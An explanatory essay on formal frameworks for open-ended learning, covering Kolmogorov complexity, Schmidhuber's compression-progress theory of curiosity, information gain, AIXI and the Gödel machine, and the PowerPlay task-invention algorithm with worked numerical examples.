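# Formal frameworks for agents that invent and solve ever-new problems

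## Problems, solvers and four meanings of endless growth

Most machine-learning systems learn from problems that people chose. To train a language model to reason, engineers collect questions with known answers. The model attempts a question, a program compares its answer with the correct one, and training adjusts the model to make correct answers more likely. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, object that this approach ties the supply of questions to human effort, and that a system more able than its teachers might learn little from their questions. A smaller group of systems make up their own problems, solve them, and use what they learned to make up more. This subject is usually called open-ended learning, and its formal branch dates from work on artificial curiosity around 1990.

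A child with wooden blocks does something similar. Most children can stack two small objects by 15 months, according to the CDC's *Important Milestones*, a checklist from the US public health agency. A child who has put one block on another reaches for a third without being told to, and tries again when the tower falls. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, the developmental psychologists Chu and Schulz (2023) suggest that the most distinctive feature of children's play is this "tendency to invent novel goals and problems for themselves". Their examples include going down a slide backwards and crossing the dining room without touching the floor. The habit can start early. *A Pragmatic Turn in the Study of Early Executive Functions*, a case study of one boy at a nursery school, found him setting his own challenges from the first session, at eight months, when he worked at ringing a bell.

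A good next problem for a child who has just stacked two blocks is to stack three, since twenty would be hopeless and two again would teach little. A machine needs an explicit rule for choosing its next problem. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, describe a cycle in which a system extracts patterns or skills from the material it has (the learning phase) and produces new material to learn from (the generation phase). They think existing methods handle the learning phase fairly well, but the generation phase remains an open problem. Careless generation makes a system worse, as happens when a language model trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output (researchers call this model collapse).

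### Tasks and solvers

In formal work, a task consists of an input, a program that checks the result, and a limit on resources. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) defines these parts explicitly. The input *I* identifies the task to the learner. The checking program *J* examines a record of what the learner perceived and did, and returns yes or no. The numbers *t* and *n* limit how many computing steps the learner may use and how large the learner may be in bits. For the child's tower, the input might be a picture of three blocks on a mat, the checker might be a program that looks for a three-block tower in the last camera frames, and the limit might be one minute.

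The checking program lets the system run without a person judging every attempt. It also restricts the system to inventing tasks that a program can check: "build a tower of three" qualifies, but "build a pretty tower" does not until someone writes a program that measures prettiness. The system of Zhao and colleagues meets this requirement because its tasks concern short Python programs, which the computer can run to find the right answer. Because of the limits, solving an old problem in half the time counts as a new task if the learner could not reach that speed before.

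The solver is the program or neural network that attempts tasks and changes as the system learns. Many designs add a proposer, a model that writes the tasks. Zhao and colleagues use one language model for both roles. At any moment the solver is a finite string of bits, encoding either program text or a network's connection weights, so we can ask how short a description of it could be. The recorded tasks are those the system has invented, solved and stored for later re-testing.

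A solver can usually do many more tasks than those recorded. For example, a program that adds numbers by the school method of carrying digits may be tested on only five sums, yet it solves every sum short enough to finish within the time limit. This ability to solve tasks outside the tested set is called generalization, and Schmidhuber expects it of both ordinary computers and neural networks. Once the solver can add, 38 + 57 is no longer a new problem, so a system that needs new problems has to spend some of its time checking whether the current solver can already solve the one it is about to propose.

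### Description length and the shortest program

Counting tasks is a poor measure of how much a solver contains, since one short adding program covers more sums than any list. Information theory offers another measure, description length, which is the number of bits needed to state some data, counting both a model of the data and whatever the model fails to predict. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald writes this as the sum L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the model (he calls it a hypothesis) and D is the data. One of his examples is a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. Instead of copying out the table, one can write down the formula for falling bodies, the heights, and the deviations of the measured times from the formula. If the formula fits well, the deviations take few bits and this description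 is shorter than the table.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. For example, the Python instruction `print("01"*500)` prints a 1,000-bit string made of "01" repeated 500 times. The instruction is 15 characters long, or 120 bits at eight bits per character. Printing a million repetitions would take only four more characters.

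Suppose we toss a fair coin 1,000 times and record the results as a string of bits. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the string will print it. There are 2^1000 strings of that length but fewer than 2^980 programs of 979 bits or less, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^20, about one in a million, has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. The chance that the string has a program of 120 bits or less, as in the first example, is below one in 2^879. For a typical string of coin flips, the best available program simply contains the whole string and prints it.

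Many data fall in between. If the coin lands on 1 only a fifth of the time, a code that exploits this bias needs about 722 bits for 1,000 tosses, plus a few bits to state the bias. The model is tiny, and nearly all of the description encodes what the model cannot predict.

The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the string, because a program can include a translator between the languages. For short strings, that fixed number can make up most of the length.

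No algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. The obvious method is to try all programs in order of length until one prints the string, but some programs run forever, and no general test separates those from programs that are merely slow. No other method works either. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could compute the Kolmogorov complexity of any string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A slightly longer program, of about 11,000 bits, could then go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are only finitely many programs of a million bits or less. But then an 11,000-bit program would print a string that only programs longer than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

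A computer can find only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description. Any compression program supplies one, and a better compressor may lower it. Compression progress is the number of bits by which an improved compressor shortens the description of the same stored data. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes physics in these terms: Newton's law of gravity shortened the description of a great many observations, general relativity shortened it again, and most physicists suspect that it can be shortened further.

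### Four things that could grow without limit

*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) notes that open-endedness still lacks a rigorous definition and proposes one based on whether better performance keeps requiring new information. Open-endedness is hard to define partly because a system can grow in several respects, and growth in one does not bring growth in the others.

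List growth means the number of recorded tasks keeps rising. This is easy to observe but also to fake. A finished addition program could record one more sum every day without changing, unless a rule requires that the previous solver fail each new task.

Scope growth means that the set of all tasks the solver can solve, tested or not, keeps gaining tasks and never loses any. Re-testing the recorded tasks does not guarantee this, because a change to the solver can preserve its success on all of them and still make it fail on untested tasks it could solve before. A solver's scope can also be infinite without growing. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) contrasts systems that store and replay whole solutions with systems that have a small set of basic operations and rules for combining them. The paper calls everything reachable by combining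 these operations the closure. A few operations can have an infinite closure, but the closure stays the same as long as the operations and rules do.

Content growth means that the shortest description of the solver grows without limit. *Zipf's law, unbounded complexity and open-ended evolution* (2016) adopts a closely related axiom for evolving systems: for any number N, the system's complexity exceeds N at some point. According to *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016), a program that merely lists all strings in order already counts as open-ended by such a measure, even though the program itself never gets longer. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) stresses that a fixed program can generate unbounded apparent complexity without becoming more complex itself.

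The same reasoning limits the information content of any learning system that runs deterministically and receives nothing from outside. One can reproduce its millionth solver from just the starting program and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write down. For the billionth solver, the number takes about 30 bits. Information content can grow faster than this only if the system receives new bits from an environment or a source of randomness.

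Transfer means improvement on tasks or data that the system did not make itself. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) tests for it with two networks, neither of which trains on natural data. One writes small programs, and the other learns to predict their output. With more computing, the second network gets steadily better at predicting real text, images and speech. (The team did use scores on some text and DNA to tune the training settings, which it acknowledges as a small leak.) Such transfer is not guaranteed in general. Schmidhuber pointed out in 2011 that one can always design outside tasks that gain nothing from the self-made ones, and that the self-made ones may even slow the search for a solution.

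### A solver that grows for ever and learns nothing useful

A lookup table with unlimited storage is a toy solver that shows how these meanings differ. On day *n* the system tosses a coin ten times and stores the results under the number *n*. The day's task consists of the input *n*, a checker that compares the solver's output with the ten stored bits, and a time limit of a few steps per digit of *n*. The previous day's table has no entry under *n*, so the old solver fails and the new one succeeds. All earlier entries stay unchanged. For comparison, a second table stores ten 1s each day instead of the coin results.

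| After 1,000 days | Table of coin flips | Table of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tasks the solver can solve | the same 1,000 | the same 1,000 |
| Shortest description | about 10,000 bits | a short fixed rule plus about 10 bits for the day number |
| Gain on sums, towers or English text | none | none |

List growth, scope growth and content growth all continue forever in both tables, though content growth is very slow in the second. Transfer is zero every day. The coin-flip table has a much longer description, but all of the extra length is noise, so content growth alone is a doubtful measure of learning.

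The example is less artificial than it looks. Schmidhuber describes a simple version of his own framework in which each new task has a number that selects a separate piece of code. Old tasks then stay solvable automatically, but nothing learned for one task carries over to the next unless the new code happens to call the old. He argues that a system could not pile up trivial tasks this way forever, because storage would run out and the solver would then have to use the same code for several tasks. He also expects reusing old code to be quicker on many machines long before then, but leaves this to experiment. With unlimited storage and a search that finds new table entries faster than anything else, the solver would keep adding entries instead of reusing code.

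### Four accounts of how to choose the next problem

How a system picks its problems largely determines whether it ends up as a lookup table or as something better. Many designs express this choice as an intrinsic reward, which an agent gives itself for learning or exploring, apart from any goal set from outside. Intrinsic reward matters most when external rewards, such as points for winning a game, are rare. For example, a robot that scores only when it has finished a wall will almost never score by moving at random, so it needs another reward for finding out what bricks do. Schmidhuber argues on these grounds for building in curiosity from the start. He assumes that a better explanation of the past helps with tasks that come from outside, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

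Four formal accounts of the choice have gained a following:

- Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber have lately extended, directs the agent towards data that its compressor can learn to shorten, with a reward in proportion to the bits saved.
- PowerPlay, the framework that Schmidhuber published in 2011, searches for the easiest task to find and verify that the old solver fails and a modified solver solves, without losing any recorded task.
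- For Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, what counts is that the system's output stays novel to an observer and yet becomes easier to predict the more of it the observer has studied.
- Zhao and colleagues reward a proposer for problems of middling difficulty, which the current solver sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, as do the makers of R-Zero, the method on which *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) builds.

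## Curiosity as progress in compression

Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity began with prediction error rather than compression. In 1990 he designed a system of two neural networks: a controller that chose actions and a world model that predicted what the sensors would register next. Training reduced the world model's errors, while the controller earned a reward in proportion to them. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) describes this as asking and answering questions. By acting, the controller asks "What happens if I do that?", and it is rewarded only when the model gets the answer wrong. Once the model has learned the answer, the reward disappears and the controller has to try something else. Nobody has to supply the system with problems, because the controller produces them by acting.

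The scheme works well in many deterministic worlds but fails when there is random noise. If the agent watches a television showing white noise, the model will mispredict the next picture however long it trains, so the controller gets a high reward for staring at the screen forever. A regular pattern that is too complicated for the network to learn has the same effect. Schmidhuber later called the 1990 design optimistic because it was based on the assumption that a model with large errors was about to improve.

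### Rewarding improvement instead of error

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, replaced the reward for prediction error with a reward for expected improvement. He added a network that estimates how reliable the model's predictions are in each situation, and rewarded the controller for changes in that estimate. When the agent observes white noise, the estimate soon settles at "very unreliable", so the reward stops even though the errors stay large. A second version trains a network to predict how each learning step will change the model's output. Random data push the output alternately up and down, so the expected change is about zero.

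He tested the idea in an artificial world of 100 states, which reacted to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The score counted only the model's errors in predicting the fixed reactions. The curious agent reduced these errors up to ten times faster than an agent that moved at random, because it found the states where it could still learn and concentrated on them. Random movement is a weak baseline, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not how well.

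### Information gain

An agent can learn the odds of a loaded die even though it cannot predict the next roll. *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1995) describes a reward for this kind of learning. For each state-action pair, the agent counts how often it has tried the pair and how often each next state followed. It divides the second count by the first to estimate the probability of each next state. The reward is how much a new trial changes these estimates, a quantity called information gain. The paper tries three ways of measuring the change, including one based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

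Suppose an action leads to a left or a right room with equal chance. After ten trials, five each way, the agent estimates both probabilities at 0.5. If the next trial leads left, the estimates move to 6/11 and 5/11, a total change of about 0.09. After 1,000 trials, one more trial changes them by only about 0.001. An agent rewarded for these changes therefore gets noticeable reward from a random source only until it knows the odds well.

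The first test world had ten states and ten actions. In nine of the states every action had a fixed result, while in the tenth every action led to any of the ten states with equal probability. Nearly everything worth learning was in the tenth state, and the curious agent learned to go there as quickly as possible. After 1,024 trials its estimates were much worse than those of an agent moving at random. It overtook the random agent somewhere between 8,000 and 16,000 trials, and after 262,144 its remaining error was a third as large as the random agent's. In a world of 100 states, the curious agent took 26 million trials to reach a level of knowledge for which random exploration needed 1.6 billion.

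Baldi and Itti showed in 2005 that the same quantity explains certain patterns of human visual attention better than some earlier measures. But an agent that only estimates probabilities misses many regularities. Schmidhuber (2010) points out in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* that the digits of π look random to a learner that counts how often each digit follows a few others, even though a short program can print them all.

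### Counting the bits of the model

Rewards for better prediction also usually ignore the size of the model. A lookup table that stores every past coin flip would count as learning with each new flip, because it "predicts" its stored history perfectly. Description length includes the size of the model, so storing the flips in a table yields no compression. Herrmann and Schmidhuber conclude that information gain, learning progress and compression progress overlap heavily, but that none of them includes the others.

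In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, Schmidhuber (2006) wrote down a general scheme that scores the model on everything the agent has experienced so far. A year later, in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) restated it in terms of compression. The 2010 theory has four components:

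1. a model that predicts or compresses the growing history of what the agent has sensed and done;
2. a learning algorithm that keeps improving this model;
3. a reward that measures each improvement;
4. a reinforcement learner, meaning a program that learns from experience which actions bring the most reward over time.

The simplest form of the reward is

reward = C(old, h) − C(new, h)

where h is the stored history, "old" and "new" are the compressor before and after a learning step, and C is the description length of h under that compressor.

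*Artificial Curiosity for Autonomous Space Exploration* (Graziano, Glasmachers and colleagues) gives the example of a rover that records the temperature on a planet once a minute. The rover can save space by storing the starting time once instead of a date and time for every reading. Later it may detect that the temperature rises every morning and falls every evening, and store one daily curve and the deviations from it. Its reward at each step is the number of bits saved.

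Schmidhuber splits the computation into two loops that run in parallel. In one, the controller acts, observes the result and collects any reward that has arrived. In the other, the compressor measures how well it compresses the stored history, trains on that history, measures again and sends the difference to the controller as a reward. Training may take a long time, so a reward can arrive long after the action that made it possible, and the controller then has to determine which action led to it.

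### A numerical example

Suppose an agent watches three screens, each showing 1,000 bits a day. The first alternates between 0 and 1, a pattern the compressor already contains. The second follows two rules that the compressor lacks. Every bit appears twice in a row, and with the duplicates removed, the same block of 50 bits keeps repeating. The third shows coin flips. We assume that each rule takes 20 bits to state, and we ignore the few bits that give the length of the history. The learning algorithm finds the doubling rule on day 1 and the repeating block on day 2.

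| Bits needed for the history so far | Day 1, old → new | Day 2, old → new | Day 3, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating bits | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 |
| Doubled, repeating block | 1,000 → 520 | 1,020 → 90 | 90 → 90 |
| Coin flips | 1,000 → 1,000 | 2,000 → 2,000 | 3,000 → 3,000 |
| All three screens | 2,020 → 1,540 | 3,040 → 2,110 | 3,110 → 3,110 |
| Reward | 480 | 930 | 0 |

Only the second screen produces any reward, and it produces none from day 3 onward. For a fixed history, the total reward cannot exceed the difference in length between the first description and the shortest one. Under the 1990 reward, all the reward from day 3 onward would come from the noise, because the model would predict the first two screens perfectly but still get about 500 coin flips a day wrong.

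The example also shows why both compressors must work on the same data. The agent makes its biggest discovery on day 2, yet its total description grows from 1,540 bits to 2,110 because 3,000 new bits have come in. If it subtracted today's total from yesterday's, it would receive a penalty of 570 for that day. Comparing the average description length per bit of data would not help, because an agent could then watch noise in the morning, sit in a dark room in the afternoon and count the difference as progress.

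Scoring the compressor on the whole history also shows when it has lost an old rule, because it then needs more bits for the old data. A score based only on the last few observations would not reflect this loss.

### The case for the theory

Schmidhuber's main argument for rewarding progress is that the same rule works for both completely predictable and completely unpredictable input. An agent in a dark room soon predicts its unchanging input perfectly and can't improve further, while an agent in front of white noise never improves at all, so both have a reason to leave. He contrasts this with the approach of the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, whose agents choose actions that make their input more predictable. Friston's group is aware of the obvious objection that such an agent should find a dark, silent room and stay there.

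For Schmidhuber, how rewarding a work of art is depends on what the observer already knows and can learn, so he does not need the ideal ratio between the expected and the unexpected that earlier writers on aesthetics had looked for. A song that someone has just heard ten times in a row offers nothing new, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality may seem like noise. The most rewarding song lies between these extremes, and it too becomes boring eventually.

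What the agent finds interesting therefore changes as it learns. Douglas Lenat wrote the measure of interest for his discovery program EURISKO in advance, and it fitted less and less well as the program built new concepts from old ones. Compression progress avoids this problem, at least in principle, because each discovery changes what is left to discover. Rewarding compression progress also need not distract an agent from its other goals for long. The agent is rewarded for each discovery only once but for food every day, so external rewards eventually dominate in a world that it can learn completely.

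The experimental support is much weaker than the argument. Schmidhuber acknowledged in 2006 that he knew of no experiment that had used the measures that score the model on its whole history. The systems of the 1990s used approximations in small artificial worlds. In several experiments, curiosity helped these systems collect external reward faster, but Storck and colleagues report that exploration helped with a goal in one environment and hindered it in another.

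The claims about people are mostly informal. Schmidhuber recalls that he grinned whenever he got better at juggling three balls, and that his small daughter grinned too when she first stood up by herself. In 2008 he proposed an experiment in which people would rate their enjoyment while learning to predict sequences of events. If he is right, they should enjoy themselves most while their predictions are improving fastest, and the enjoyment should fade once the predictions are perfect.

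### Two modules that bet against each other

The 1990 controller could only test the model's predictions of every detail of the next input. If a camera has a million pixels, the model has to predict them all, even if the only interesting fact is whether a tower has fallen over. Between 1997 and 2002, Schmidhuber developed a system whose experiments could test anything a program can check. These experiments come close to explicit tasks, since each is a program that runs for a while and ends with a yes or a no. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the experiment tests whether storage cell 15 contains the value 5 after the program has run.

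Two modules, which Schmidhuber called the left brain and the right brain, design these experiments together. Either can propose an experiment and bet on its outcome. The other can refuse the bet or accept it by predicting the opposite. If it accepts, the computer runs the experiment. The winner gains 1 point, and the loser loses 1 and learns from the result.

Suppose the left module puts the probability of a yes at 90% and the right module puts it at 10%. Each expects to gain 0.8 points on average (0.9 minus 0.1), so both agree to bet. The experiment comes out yes, and the right module loses a point to the left one and revises its estimate. Next time both expect a yes, so neither can win points from the other on this question. If the experiment is a fair coin toss, both modules estimate 50%, the expected gain is zero, and running it only wastes time. The modules can thus earn points only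 where they make confident but different predictions, and learning from a bet removes the disagreement, so they have to invent new experiments to keep earning.

Since computing time also counts against the modules, they do best with experiments that take little time to find and run, and they can build new programs from parts of old ones. Schmidhuber reports that the system went through several stages of development, both with and without external reward. If both modules predict the same wrong answer with high confidence, however, neither will bet against it, and the experiment that would correct them never takes place. The design also comes without any proof that it makes the best use of its computing time.

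Herrmann and colleagues rebuilt part of this idea with modern neural networks. Their controller generates the weights of a second network, which serves as the experiment. This network acts for some time and then outputs a yes or a no, which a third network predicts beforehand. In one setup, the controller's reward depends on the prediction error, which is safe because that environment contains no randomness. In another, the reward is the information gain. Each time step slightly reduces the reward, so the controller starts with short experiments and should turn to longer ones only when the short ones stop being surprising. These experiments helped the agent find a hidden goal in a simulated force field.

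### What the designer has to choose

Schmidhuber states that his theory specifies what a curious system should aim for, but not how to achieve it. The most important choice left open is the compressor, because it determines what counts as noise. If the 50-bit block on the second screen contains as many 0s as 1s, a compressor that only counts single bits will never shorten it, and an agent using that compressor will find the second screen as worthless as the coin flips. Graziano and colleagues note that it is hard in principle to tell a random phenomenon from a pattern that the observer misses, and the output of a good pseudorandom generator is such a pattern.

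A suitable compressor is useful only if the learning algorithm can find the right settings for it. A neural network may be large enough to represent both rules of the second screen, but training may get stuck before it finds them. The agent would then lose interest in a source that still contained patterns it had not learned.

One of Schmidhuber's measures of compression counts only the length of the program that reproduces the history. Another adds the logarithm of the program's running time, so halving the time counts as much as saving one bit. A rule that saves 10 bits but makes the program 1,024 (2^10) times slower therefore yields a reward of 10 under the first measure and none under the second.

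Storing an agent's entire history may be feasible. Schmidhuber estimates that half of the brain's synapses could hold a lifetime of input at about 100,000 bits per second, comparable to a film of reasonable resolution. But testing a compressor on the entire history takes longer as the history grows, so practical systems use only a small part of it for testing.

The last major choice is how far ahead the agent plans. In the full theory, it maximizes the expected sum of all rewards until the end of its life. Suppose the agent can watch only one screen at a time, and a fourth screen would yield a reward of 500 on the first day and nothing afterwards. If the agent plans one day ahead, it chooses the fourth screen, since the second yields only 480 that day. If it plans two days ahead, it chooses the second, which yields 1,410 in total.

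An agent can plan like this only if it can predict progress it has not yet made. Schmidhuber's 2010 paper describes a simple world where this is possible. Every red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box holds noise. After opening a few of each, the agent can learn to open the next red box, although it has never seen what is inside. Most worlds lack such clear cues. The agent also has to foresee that a source of progress will run out, and Schmidhuber notes that ordinary reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to act optimally when rewards shrink in this way.

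### The ideal version

Once the designer has fixed a compressor and its learning algorithm, the best way to choose actions is, in theory, to use AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment whose behaviour a program could describe, and weights each one by how likely it is given the history so far. It then finds the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward, carries out the first action, and repeats the process with the new observation. If the reward is compression progress, AIXI becomes an ideally curious agent.

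No computer can run AIXI, because AIXI would have to consider infinitely many environments. Hutter also defined a computable version, but it may be slower than a practical program by an enormous constant factor. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program and searches for proofs about its own future performance. It rewrites its code only when it has proved that the change will bring more reward than continuing to search.

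Schmidhuber concedes that none of these designs specifies how a real agent can best use a limited number of operations per second, say 10 trillion. Until someone solves that problem, he writes, practical systems have to rely on approximations and rules of thumb.

Schmidhuber also defines optimal curiosity only relative to the limits of the chosen compressor. AIXI would make the best possible choices for that compressor, which might be very poor. If the compressor could only count single bits, even AIXI would have no reason to watch the second screen.

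## PowerPlay: the easiest problem the old solver fails and the new one solves

An ideally curious agent would have to predict its own learning, which no practical system does well. Schmidhuber designed PowerPlay as a version of curiosity that an ordinary computer can run. It takes the first new task that passes its test, records it and starts looking for the next, without planning ahead.

PowerPlay searches through pairs that consist of a task and a change to the solver, whereas conventional search fixes the task and looks only for a solver. Schmidhuber argues that progress often comes sooner this way, even though there are far more such pairs than solvers, because the system can choose a task whose solution is quick to find. For example, a student can prove some theorem missing from the textbook within an hour, even if proving one particular theorem may take years.

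### One round, step by step

The basic version, Variant I, works in rounds. At the start of a round, the system has a solver and a list of recorded tasks, all of which the solver can solve. A search algorithm then generates programs, called candidates, and runs each for a limited time. A candidate has three jobs, which it can do in any order:

1. Task invention: it writes down a new task.
2. Solver modification: it computes a changed copy of the current solver.
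3. Correctness demonstration: it shows that the current solver fails the new task, and that the changed solver solves the new task and all the recorded ones.

If a candidate finishes all three jobs in time, the system adds the task to the list, adopts the changed solver, stores the candidate for later use and starts the next round. Otherwise, it undoes the changes and tries another candidate.

Suppose the only recorded task is to count the 1s in 1101. A candidate writes the task "reverse 1101 within 100 steps" and adds a short reversing routine to a copy of the solver. It runs the current solver on the new task for 100 steps and gets a wrong answer or none. Then it runs the changed solver on both tasks and gets 3 and 1011, so the system accepts the new task and the changed solver.

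The time limit makes it possible to show that the current solver fails, since without one the candidate might wait forever for an answer.

A faster solution to an old task counts as a new task, so the system could fill its list with speed-ups of a single step. The designer can prevent this by requiring a minimum saving. A size limit applies to the whole solver for as long as the task is on the list, so one task with a limit of 5,000 bits keeps all later solvers below 5,000 bits. A designer who wants the solver to keep growing has to leave this limit out.

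### Checking that the solver has kept its recorded tasks

The simplest check is to run the changed solver on every recorded task. With a million tasks on the list, each serious candidate needs a million runs. Schmidhuber expects that this job may take more time than the other two.

A robot in the real world cannot repeat an old task under exactly the same conditions. The candidate therefore feeds the changed solver the recorded inputs from the original run and checks that the solver responds with the same actions. A robot that once stacked three blocks passes by repeating its old movements in response to the old camera images. A better way of stacking would fail, because the recording does not contain what the camera would have shown if the robot had moved differently. Schmidhuber accepts this and treats the same goal in changed surroundings as a different task, even if the only change is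 noise in the inputs.

A more general method is to search for a proof. The designer stores axioms that describe how each instruction changes the solver's state and how much time and memory it uses. The candidate then looks for a proof that the changed solver meets all the conditions. Such a proof can cover a million tasks without running any of them, for example by showing that none of the old inputs ever leads to the changed code. The Gödel machine has much more to prove, because its proofs concern all its future reward. They must also allow for all possible later changes to the machine, as Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. PowerPlay's proof concerns a finite list of tasks with fixed limits, so a candidate that finds no proof can still test the changed solver on those tasks.

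The system can also save time by tracking which parts of the solver each task uses. If 30 recorded tasks use one connection of a neural network and 12 use another, the system has to re-test at most 42 tasks for a candidate that changes only those two connections, however long the list is. This helps only if most tasks use a small part of the solver, but in an ordinary network nearly every connection affects every output. *First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) therefore uses a network that can solve a task with a fraction of its connections. Because candidates that affect few old tasks take less time to test, the search also tends to produce solvers with fairly independent parts.

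Finally, the system can freeze old code and allow only additions. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) had already used this method to solve a given series of tasks one after another. That system runs each program while still writing it, and adds an instruction only when the program reaches the end of its existing code. If a program solves the first nine tasks without needing more code, and the system then extends it to solve task ten, the program still finishes the first nine before reaching the new code. Its behavior on them is unchanged, so the system only has to test it on task ten.

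The same reasoning applies to untested tasks. If the old program could solve a task without requesting more code, the extended program can solve it too, as long as the old part cannot read what comes after it and no size limit interferes. Extending a program is therefore much safer than revising it. But extensions cannot repair a bad beginning, so the 2004 system spends only half its time on them. In the other half it tries fresh programs, which it must test on all tasks so far. A fresh program that passes may still lack untested abilities that the old one had.

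### The search order

PowerPlay can use many search methods, including evolutionary ones. The main version uses a time-sharing method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973. The designer gives every possible program p a prior weight P(p), and all the weights together add up to at most 1. A common choice is to halve the weight for each additional bit of length, so that a 20-bit program has a weight of 2^-20, about one in a million. (The sum stays within 1 if no program is the beginning of another.)

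In each round of PowerPlay, the search proceeds as follows:

1. Set a total limit of T steps, starting with a very small T.
2. Run each program p for at most P(p) × T steps, and skip programs for which this is less than one step.
3. If no program has succeeded, double T and go back to step 2.

Because the weights add up to at most 1, one pass through step 2 takes at most T steps. As T grows, programs with high weights run longer, and programs with lower weights run for the first time.

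Suppose some program p would succeed after f steps, including the demonstration. It succeeds in the first pass in which P(p) × T is at least f, that is, T is at least f/P(p). Since T doubles with each pass, T is less than 2f/P(p) in that pass. The pass takes at most T steps, and the earlier passes together take less than T (T/2 + T/4 + T/8 and so on). The whole search therefore takes fewer than 2T steps, which is less than 4f/P(p).

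Undoing a candidate's changes takes no longer than running it, so undoing them at most doubles the bound. The 2004 system loses another factor of 2 by dividing its time between extensions and fresh programs. Schmidhuber gives a total factor of 8 for that system because he allows a factor of 2 for the repeated doubling, while the worst case above has 4.

These small factors hardly matter compared with 1/P(p). Theorists call the method optimal because 1/P(p) does not depend on the size of the problem. If the fastest program for factoring numbers has a weight of 2^-500, the search is slower than that program by the same factor for small and large numbers. But no computer could finish such a search, and Schmidhuber quotes Levin: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." This is less of a problem for PowerPlay because it does not have to find any particular program. The bound holds for every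 candidate that would pass, so the round can take no longer than the lowest of these bounds.

### "Simplest" means first found

Suppose two candidates would pass in the current round. One produces an easy pair of task and solver, and the other a deeper pair.

| | Easy pair | Deeper pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 2^-20 | 2^-40 |
| Steps needed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First limit T that is large enough | 2^30 | 2^50 |
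| Total search, at most | about 2.1 billion steps | about 2.3 quadrillion steps |
| Time at a billion steps per second | 2 seconds | 26 days |

The system finds the easy pair within about two seconds, records it and starts the next round with a small T again. It never reaches the deeper pair.

The title of the PowerPlay paper refers to "the simplest still unsolvable problem", and the search order defines "simplest" exactly. In *Frontier Search*, Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues explain that Levin's method favours programs with a low sum of length in bits and logarithm of running time. One of Schmidhuber's measures of compression weighs the two in the same way. With 1,000 steps counted as about 2^10, the easy pair scores 20 + 10 = 30 and the deeper pair 40 + 10 = 50. A 20-bit program that runs for a billion steps would also score about 50. Sun and colleagues describe a search that can weigh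 length and time differently, although some weightings make the search much slower.

The running time includes the time for inventing the task and checking the result, so the "simplest" task need not be the one a teacher would call easiest. If solving an easy-looking task means changing code that 100,000 recorded tasks depend on, the candidate has to re-test all of them, and PowerPlay will first find an odd little task that affects no others.

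The weight of the deeper pair can rise over time because later candidates can read, copy and edit everything the system has stored. Suppose the system has recorded a thousand tasks, and the code for one of them could replace 25 of the 40 bits. Pointing to one item among a thousand takes about 10 bits, so the new candidate needs 25 bits in all, and the search takes about a minute instead of 26 days. This speedup is not guaranteed, because Schmidhuber expects useful pieces of code to become harder to locate as the store grows.

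His 2004 system shows how much a good series of tasks can help. It first learned to write a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, for every number up to 30, which took about a third of a day on a personal computer. It then learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Within a few more days it could solve the puzzle for up to 30 disks, which takes more than a billion moves. Reusing earlier code made the search about a thousand times faster.

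But people had chosen that series of tasks. Schmidhuber points out that the system does not invent a suitable series of easier tasks, and that a badly chosen series can take longer than solving the final task directly. PowerPlay invents its own tasks, but it chooses them because they are quick to find and check, so nothing ensures that they lead toward any particular goal.

### One general skill rules out many tasks

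Suppose the solver cannot yet copy strings. A candidate proposes the task "given 1011, output 1011" and adds a loop that copies the input bit by bit. The system records this one task. If a candidate in the next round proposes copying 0010, the task does not count as new because the solver can already do it. The same is true of every other string, as long as the task allows enough time. Schmidhuber mentions copying as a trivial task that the system may accept at first but must reject once its earlier solutions generalize. After that, a copying task can qualify only if it has a tighter time or size limit.

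However, PowerPlay does not force the solver to learn the general skill. A candidate could also pass by adding a table entry that gives the answer 1011 for the input 1011. The next string would then still be a new task. Any candidate that proposes a copying task has to specify a string that the current solver cannot copy, so the choice between a loop and one more table entry depends on which takes less computation to write and check. If the table entry does, the solver grows into a lookup table.

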